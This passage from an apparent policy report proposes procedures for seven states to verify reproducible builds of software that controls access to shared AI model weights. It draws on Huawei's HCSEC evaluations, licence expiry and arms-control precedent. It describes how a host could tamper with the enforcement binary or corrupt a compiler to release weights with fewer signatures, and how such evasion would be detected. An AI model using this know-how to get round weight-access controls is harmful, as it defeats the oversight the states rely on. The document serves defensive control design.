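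By the end of 2019 the centre had verified equivalence for eight product builds, in a year when it completed 42 product evaluations. Huawei promised equivalence for all officially released carrier products sold in Britain from December 2020. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the work remained a "bespoke project" for Britain rather than a normal result of Huawei's build process, so the NCSC doubted that it would last. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) also gives a figure of eight builds for 2020, without making clear whether they were the same eight, and calls the progress in line with expectations. The Board also found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software engineering that year.

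The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects it found. This was a judgement about the company's engineering, and it does not show that every binary in use was clean. When almost every build fails to match for innocent reasons, q in the formula is close to 1, and a mismatch barely changes the probability of tampering, which stays at about 0.1 per cent in the example. The centre's mismatches therefore provided almost no evidence about tampering, and an attacker could have hidden an altered binary among them.

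### How a build among equals would differ

In the British case a customer was checking its supplier. Huawei wrote the software, built it and employed the people who examined it. Nobody else had a matching result, so the centre had no one to exchange inputs or machines with. The NCSC could not rely on checks in other countries either. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators, and it had no evidence that these versions were used elsewhere. The seven states, by contrast, would all check the same binary, so each state's match or mismatch would help the other six.

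Britain also had more authority than any of the seven would have. The HCSEC Oversight Board worked by consensus, but the terms of reference published with its 2018 report gave GCHQ the final decision in a disagreement. In an extreme case the NCSC could direct Huawei to make repairs, and it did so once in 2019. No one would have this authority over a government that hosts the weights, so the states would need an agreed rule for who decides while a mismatch is unresolved.

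The British standard was also looser. The centre looked for binaries equivalent to the released ones, with any differences easy to explain, rather than identical files. That was probably the most it could expect from a large commercial product already in use across the country. Huawei's equipment kept running during the investigation, whereas the seven states can refuse to install a new version of a small program until the hashes match.

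Some of the centre's practical difficulties would carry over to rebuilding enforcement software. The centre depended on Huawei for its inputs, and in 2019 the company filled 5 of 30 hardware requests and 3 of 27 software requests late. One of the late software deliveries delayed a review. The joint archive of inputs would reduce the risk of such delays, and it should include the binary and build logs from every release.

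American trade restrictions on Huawei also covered the centre from 2019 and sometimes delayed or blocked its purchases of testing tools and equipment. In November 2020 the centre moved to a new company that was not on the American list, a move that Huawei and the NCSC considered the only way to keep it running. A rebuilder in the seven-state case could also lose access to foreign tools during a dispute, so each state should store its own copies of diffoscope, disassemblers and other diagnostic software along with the compiler.

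Huawei had a commercial reason to cooperate, since it wanted to keep selling equipment in Britain, but verifying eight builds took eight years from the first attempt. A host that had tampered with the binary would have good reason to delay each step.

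## What the states do while a mismatch is open

Engineers may need days or weeks to explain a mismatch, and meanwhile the states must decide what the machines holding the weights may do. No published agreement or proposal appears to set out a procedure for this. The closest is a draft treaty to halt work on superintelligence, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). If the treaty's technical body decides that it cannot verify what a group of AI chips is doing, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. The draft covers doubts about how operators use their chips but does not mention doubts about whether a program matches its source. The procedure below is therefore this report's own reasoning, with parts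 borrowed from arms-control treaties and from proposals for controlling AI chips.

### Four things the machines could do

If a mismatch appears before a version goes into use, the machines are still running the fallback binary, and the states only go without the new version's improvements while they wait. A mismatch that appears afterwards is more serious, because the disputed program may already have released the weights to someone who should not have them. A late mismatch can appear even though at least five states reported a match, for example if a state that missed the deadline finishes its build late, or if a state repeats the build with a compiler unrelated to the agreed one.

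In both cases the states can keep running the disputed version, run the fallback binary, allow only minimal activity, or lock everything. Under minimal activity, the machines would continue work that all seven states had already approved, but nobody could obtain the decryption key for anything new. The table compares what each default gives to a host that has tampered with the binary and to a state that only wants delay.

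| Mismatch found | Default | What a host that has tampered gains | What a state that wants delay gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Install the new version anyway | Its altered program goes into use | Nothing |
| Before use | Stay on the fallback binary | Nothing | The old version stays, with any flaws the new one would have fixed |
| Before use | Minimum of activity | Nothing | Most work stops because of a program nobody is running |
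| Before use | Lock everything | Nothing, unless it has its own copy of the weights | All work stops |
| After use | Carry on | It keeps its altered program for as long as it can prolong the investigation | Nothing |
| After use | Return to the fallback binary | Nothing, unless the fallback has the same alteration | The others go back to an older version |
| After use | Minimum of activity | Nothing, if something other than the suspect program enforces the limit | Most work stops |
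| After use | Lock everything | Nothing, unless it has its own copy of the weights | All work stops because of one report |

The states should not carry on as normal while a mismatch is open, because that rewards a host for dragging out the investigation. A lock is also risky, because it would let any one state shut the system down by reporting a mismatch. It would also help a state that had already stolen the weights, since that state would keep its copy while the others lost access to theirs.

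The fallback binary is usually the best default because neither kind of state gains much from it. But a state that knows of a flaw in version 7 could report a false mismatch in version 8 to bring the flaw back. Version 7 may also have the same problem as version 8. If the agreed compiler is suspect, so is every version built with it, and going back to one of them achieves nothing. In either case, the states should allow only a minimum of activity until they know more.

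The states cannot trust a suspect program to limit itself, so something else has to enforce the minimum. It could be a much smaller program that the states matched separately, or representatives of several states in the data centre who disconnect the machines from outside networks and guard the stored key. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar idea for AI chips, a restrictive set of baseline rules that applies when the current rules expire. The baseline would always allow small computations, and might also allow particular jobs that certain authorities had irrevocably approved, such as running a model already confirmed as safe. Aarne and Petrie think this would be technically very hard to build into early versions of the hardware.

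### Versions that expire

A default is of little use if the host ignores it. One remedy is for every version to stop working after a fixed time unless the states renew it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the companion to Aarne and Petrie's report, describes how this could work for AI chips. Each chip would need a new signed licence at regular intervals, and the licence would set the lowest version number allowed to run. A clock or counter on the device would measure the time. Licences could arrive by any channel, including a one-way link that lets data in but not out, so the machines would never have to be online.

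The length of the licence limits how long a host can defy the other states. With three-month licences, a host that refuses to switch to the fallback could run the disputed version for up to three months, or six weeks on average if disputes begin at random times. Two-week licences would reduce the maximum to two weeks, but the states would have to sign 26 licences a year instead of four. A separate component, such as the program that loads the enforcement software, must check the licence, because an altered version of the enforcement software could ignore the expiry date.

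Licences with a minimum version number also block a return to an older version. The states normally want this, but the licences need an exception for the fallback binary. The simplest exception would be for each licence to list the hashes of the two versions that may run, the current one and its fallback.

Expiry creates a new danger if negotiations fail. Aarne and Petrie assume that all the major states must sign each update, and they point out that a state could then extract concessions by refusing. In the worst case, a state that has found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign, which would shut down everyone else's chips and increase its lead. To prevent this, they would let a smaller number of states extend the life of the current version. The number of signatures needed among the seven states determines which of them can extend a version and which can let it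 lapse.

| Signatures needed to extend | Smallest group that can keep a version running | Smallest group that can let it lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

If the states fear a host with three allies, they should require five signatures, so that those four cannot extend a version on their own. Three states could then let a version lapse by refusing to sign, but this threat is weaker if the machines fall back to minimal activity instead of locking. While a dispute is open, the states should extend only the fallback binary's licence and let the disputed version expire.

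Aarne and Petrie also warn that all the states might agree to a new version while a few secretly sign an extension of the old one for some of their own data centres, where the chips could not detect that a new version existed. Five of the seven states could do the same with a version that the other two believed had been withdrawn. *Technical Options* adds that proving that a state signed something is trivial, but proving that it did not would probably take evidence from every device that holds its key. The states could therefore treat an extension as valid only if it comes with proof that it is in the shared log, where the other states would see it.

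### What arms-control inspectors do with ambiguous findings

Arms-control bodies have long dealt with evidence too ambiguous to show whether a state has broken an agreement. Baker and colleagues list the possible responses in order of severity. The inspecting side can ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases it can demand that the other side switch off its computers during the investigation. It can also impose part of a penalty, so that a state cannot get away with a serious violation by splitting it into several ambiguous ones. Baker and colleagues place the shutdown near the end of the list because of its economic cost. The seven states can return to the fallback binary much earlier, because doing so does them little harm.

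Baker and colleagues cite studies that recommend a permanent commission of experts to deal promptly with ambiguities and technical violations. The seven states could set one up when they sign the agreement, so the engineers know each other before the first dispute.

The closest parallel to comparing hashes is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency compares what a state declares with what inspectors measure, and both with other information such as open sources. States submit itemised lists of their nuclear material, and the agency calculates whether any is missing. When a finding is ambiguous, the agency often remeasures a facility's whole stock, which Baker and colleagues note is slow and costly. The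 equivalent for the seven states is rebuilding a small program from scratch, which takes minutes of computing time.

North Korea shows what can happen when a discrepancy has no agreed default. After the country declared its nuclear material in 1992, the agency's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites, based partly on American satellite images. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its reactors but put off the question of how much plutonium it had already made. The inspectors had good evidence, but North Korea kept the disputed material throughout. In the seven-state case, the equivalent would be letting the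 host keep using the disputed binary.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the strongest system for each type of nuclear treaty had no known major failures, though these systems faced only a few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker earlier systems did fail. Governments greatly strengthened nuclear inspections only after Iraq came close to building a weapon despite them. States that share control of AI weights may not get a second chance after a failure, so they should write their procedure before the first dispute.

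### From notice to written finding

The procedure proposed here has five steps. The suggested deadlines count from the day a state reports the mismatch. They are based on the assumption that building the program takes minutes and that travel and argument take most of the time.

| Step | Deadline | If someone misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A state gives notice of the mismatch | Two days after it gets the hash | The notice still opens a dispute |
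| The host hands over the deployed binary | Day 1 | The machines lock |
| Two other states repeat the build | Day 4 | A state drawn by lot takes over |
| All seven hold a joint rebuild | Day 8 | The default stays in force |
| The engineers issue a written finding | Day 12 | The states withdraw the disputed version |

The notice must include the state's binary, its rebuild report, its build log and a copy of its inputs. The other states cannot check a hash on its own, because any 64 invented characters look like one. With the attachments, they can confirm that the binary has the reported hash and try to produce the same binary themselves. The default should therefore take effect only when the attachments are in the log.

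The reporting state and the host each choose one state to repeat the build. Each chosen state builds the program twice, once in the normal way and once from the reporting state's inputs, following the reporting state's steps. The second build matters if the reporting state did not use the agreed compiler, since a normal build would only repeat the earlier match. A reporting state that wants to keep its second compiler secret could instead ask both chosen states to run the test with second compilers of their own. If both find that the reporting state's steps produce the deployed binary, the default ends on day 4 and the reporting state examines its own machine. Otherwise, the states go on to a joint rebuild.

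Engineers from all seven states watch a joint rebuild in one room. A similar check is harder to carry out for AI computations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss repeating part of a state's declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, and call such a facility "a tall order". The joint rebuild needs only a few ordinary computers, and the source code contains nothing that the seven states have to keep from each other.

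The difficult question is whose computers to use. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, recommends treating equipment as the property of the last party that had sole control of it, even if that party bought it in a shop. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, let the host country partly dismantle the inspectors' equipment before use and store it between visits, which gave the host a chance to tamper with it.

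One solution is for each state to bring two computers and for the group to draw five of the 14 by lot. Suppose that the host and three allies have corrupted all eight of theirs. The chance that all five computers in the draw are corrupt is

(8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10) = 2.8 per cent.

If the draw includes at least one clean computer, the results will differ, and everyone in the room will see it. Drawing three computers would raise the risk of getting no clean one to 15 per cent. Using all 14 would remove that risk, but the engineers would have to guard every computer throughout the session.

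The draw must also be fair. Each state secretly picks a number from 0 to 13 and publishes a commitment to it, as with the hashes. Once all the states have revealed their numbers, they add them up, divide by 14 and take the remainder. If the numbers are 3, 11, 0, 8, 5, 13 and 6, the sum is 46 and the remainder is 4, so they use computer number 4. They repeat this until they have five computers. The result is random as long as at least one state picked its number at random. A state that refuses to reveal its number can spoil one draw, so the states should then remove its computers from the pool.

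The written finding should separate the question of which binary the agreed source produces on clean machines from the questions of what the difference does and who caused it. The joint rebuild can settle the first question with little doubt. Brotz warns that analysing what a program does, unlike comparing bits, leaves some doubt even when everything appears to be in order. The engineers should therefore be able to sign the answer about the binary without agreeing on the cause. Any state that disagrees can add a dissent.

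### What follows from each finding

The states should agree in advance on the consequences of an open mismatch, because a government is more likely to accept a rule it signed before knowing whom it would hurt.

| Finding | What happens to the software | What happens to the states |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental variation | Engineers correct the source or the specification, and all seven repeat the acceptance test | No blame; all share the costs |
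| Wrong inputs | The state rebuilds with the correct inputs, or all do so if the specification was wrong | The state explains how it got the wrong file |
| Corrupted rebuilder | The disputed version goes into use, or returns to use | The state replaces its machine and repeats its earlier rebuilds |
| Tampered binary | The machines lock until a new version passes | Another state makes the official binary; every state that reported a match produces its own binary and log |
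| False report | The disputed version goes into use, or returns to use | The state pays the costs, and its next notice has no effect until another state confirms it |
| No agreement on the cause | The states withdraw the version and build a new one | The host accepts closer inspection for the next few versions |

If the states find tampering, they must also assume that someone has copied the weights. Each state knows which requests it signed, so the seven can compare their records with the host's list of releases. The comparison would reveal any release with fewer than five signatures, unless the altered program left it out of the list.

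Closer inspection can also help after a proven violation. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state that has broken an agreement could rebuild trust by temporarily offering more transparency, though other states may wonder what else they have missed. Baker and colleagues' partial penalties suit the last row of the table. A host with one unexplained mismatch in ten years may have been unlucky, but a host with three in a year should lose the right to make the official binary.

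### Who decides, and what happens if nobody can

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an executive council whose first members are the United States and China would decide on special inspections. Any state can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. If the council agrees, the country concerned must grant access within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus, so either government could block an inspection of itself.

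The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, uses the opposite rule. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. This makes inspections much harder to block, but Baker and colleagues note that no state had ever used the procedure. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari attribute such cases to states' political reluctance to accuse a country backed by a great power. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

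Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 verification measures in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Multilateral treaties relied on inspectors from an international institution in 47 per cent of cases, and bilateral treaties in 5 per cent. They think a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The seven states could employ a small secretariat to keep the log, organise the draw and count the days, but a standing inspectorate would be excessive for one program.

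A mismatch suits an automatic trigger better than most arms control evidence, because two hashes either agree or they don't. The default should start without a vote when a valid notice enters the log. The states would vote only on ending the default early or on closing the case without an agreed finding. The host and the reporting state should abstain, which leaves five votes. If four of the five must agree, the host's three allies cannot close the case on their own.

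If the vote fails, the dispute stays open and the fallback binary keeps running. If the fallback is suspect, only the minimum of activity continues. The states can still leave this position without agreeing on blame, by building a new version that all seven match and using it while they still argue about the old one. The host has a strong reason to help because it is the state most likely to need the machines.

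A host may reject the whole procedure, refuse to hand over the binary and keep the machines running. According to Baker and colleagues, in nuclear non-proliferation other states may treat such a refusal as a sign of a violation. The licences limit how long the host can continue. After that, the other states depend on whatever pressure governments can put on one another.

### False claims and concealed ones

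A state that wants to delay an update with a false report has to submit a binary that differs from the official one and claim that its machine produced it. If the two other states build from its inputs and get the official binary, the dispute ends on day 4. The lying state could prolong the dispute by choosing an accomplice to repeat the build, which would lead to a joint rebuild and might delay the finding until day 12. If the states issue a new version every three months, 12 days is about an eighth of the time between versions.

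The procedure makes a false claim less useful, but twelve days may still be enough for a state that wants to prevent a release during a crisis. The states can prevent successive claims by handling all notices about a version together. After the case closes, a new notice about the same version should have no effect until a second state has produced the same result. Scher and colleagues limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. A similar limit on notices would be a mistake, since a host could provoke false alarms until an honest state had used up its allowance.

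A state should face a penalty whenever nobody can repeat its result, even without proof that it lied, because a lying state can blame a broken machine. Requiring a second state to confirm its next notice is mild enough to apply to honest mistakes too.

Concealment is harder to deal with. Suppose State B finds that the deployed binary accepts four signatures instead of five and tells nobody. It could later exploit the flaw with three other signers. It could also wait to reveal the tampering until that would embarrass the host most, or threaten to reveal it to gain leverage in private negotiations.

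If the states treated silence as consent, State B would lose nothing by staying silent. It would have signed no false statement, yet it would count as having accepted the binary. The rule would also help a tampering host with three allies, because a single late report would count as the one match the host still needs.

Silence should therefore count as a failure to confirm. The binary then needs five signed matches, and State B must either publish its result, sign a false report or leave a visible gap. The other states can ask about a gap, and should ask more urgently if State B published a commitment and then refused to open it, because the refusal suggests it is hiding its result. But silence, like any missing report, should not count as a mismatch.

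This rule does not cover the period after a version goes into use, when a state that reported a match may discover a problem through a second compiler. The states can cover that period by having each signature on a licence renewal include a statement that the signing state knows of no unreported mismatch in that version. A state hiding a mismatch would then have to lie in writing at every renewal or stop signing, which the others would notice.

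The states must still accept a notice that arrives late. The other states cannot prove that State B withheld the result for six months. If they rejected late notices, a state that had once kept quiet about a mismatch would have no reason to report it later, and the altered program would stay in use.

### One dispute with two endings

Version 8 of the enforcement software has been running on State A's machines for a month. All seven states' rebuilds matched it, and version 7 is the fallback. State B now has a second compiler of its own and uses it to rebuild the agreed compiler, then the software. The deployed binary's hash begins with 51ac, but the hash of State B's new binary begins with b7e0.

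- **Day 0.** State B repeats the build twice, gets b7e0 both times and enters its notice in the log with all the attachments. The difference appears only when State B avoids the agreed compiler, which also made version 7, so the machines switch to a minimum of activity. Representatives of three states guard the stored key.
- **Day 1.** State A hands over the deployed binary, and its hash begins with 51ac, as the machines' attestation says it should.
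- **Day 2.** State B chooses State G to repeat the build, and State A chooses State E. Both have second compilers that are unrelated to State B's.

In the innocent version of events, State B's compiler has a bug.

- **Day 4.** States E and G rebuild the software with their own second compilers and get 51ac. When they use State B's compiler, they get b7e0, so the cause lies in State B's inputs.
- **Day 6.** At the joint rebuild, all five computers give the same two results.
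- **Day 8.** The engineers find that State B's compiler mistranslates one conversion between number formats in the agreed compiler's source. After State B corrects this, its build gives 51ac.
- **Day 9.** The finding is accidental variation. Version 8 returns to full use, and the states share the costs. The representatives go home.

In the other version, someone has corrupted the agreed compiler.

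- **Day 4.** States E and G also get b7e0 with their own second compilers. Three unrelated compilers now agree with one another and not with the agreed one.
- **Day 6.** All five computers at the joint rebuild give 51ac with the agreed compiler and b7e0 with each of the others.
- **Day 7.** The engineers compare the two binaries and find one altered instruction, which makes four signatures enough to release the weights.
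- **Day 9.** The finding is that version 8 does not correspond to its source because the agreed compiler altered it. The seven earlier matches were honest, and the finding names no culprit. The machines lock, and the states withdraw every version made with that compiler, including version 7.
- **Day 10.** The states compare the requests they signed with State A's list of releases and find that every release on the list had at least five signatures. The altered program might have left one out, so they cannot rule out that someone has a copy of the weights.
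- **Day 24.** All seven match version 9, which they built with a clean copy of the compiler that they had made from its source using the three second compilers. They encrypt the weights with a new key and put version 9 into use. The search for whoever corrupted the compiler continues separately and may take years.
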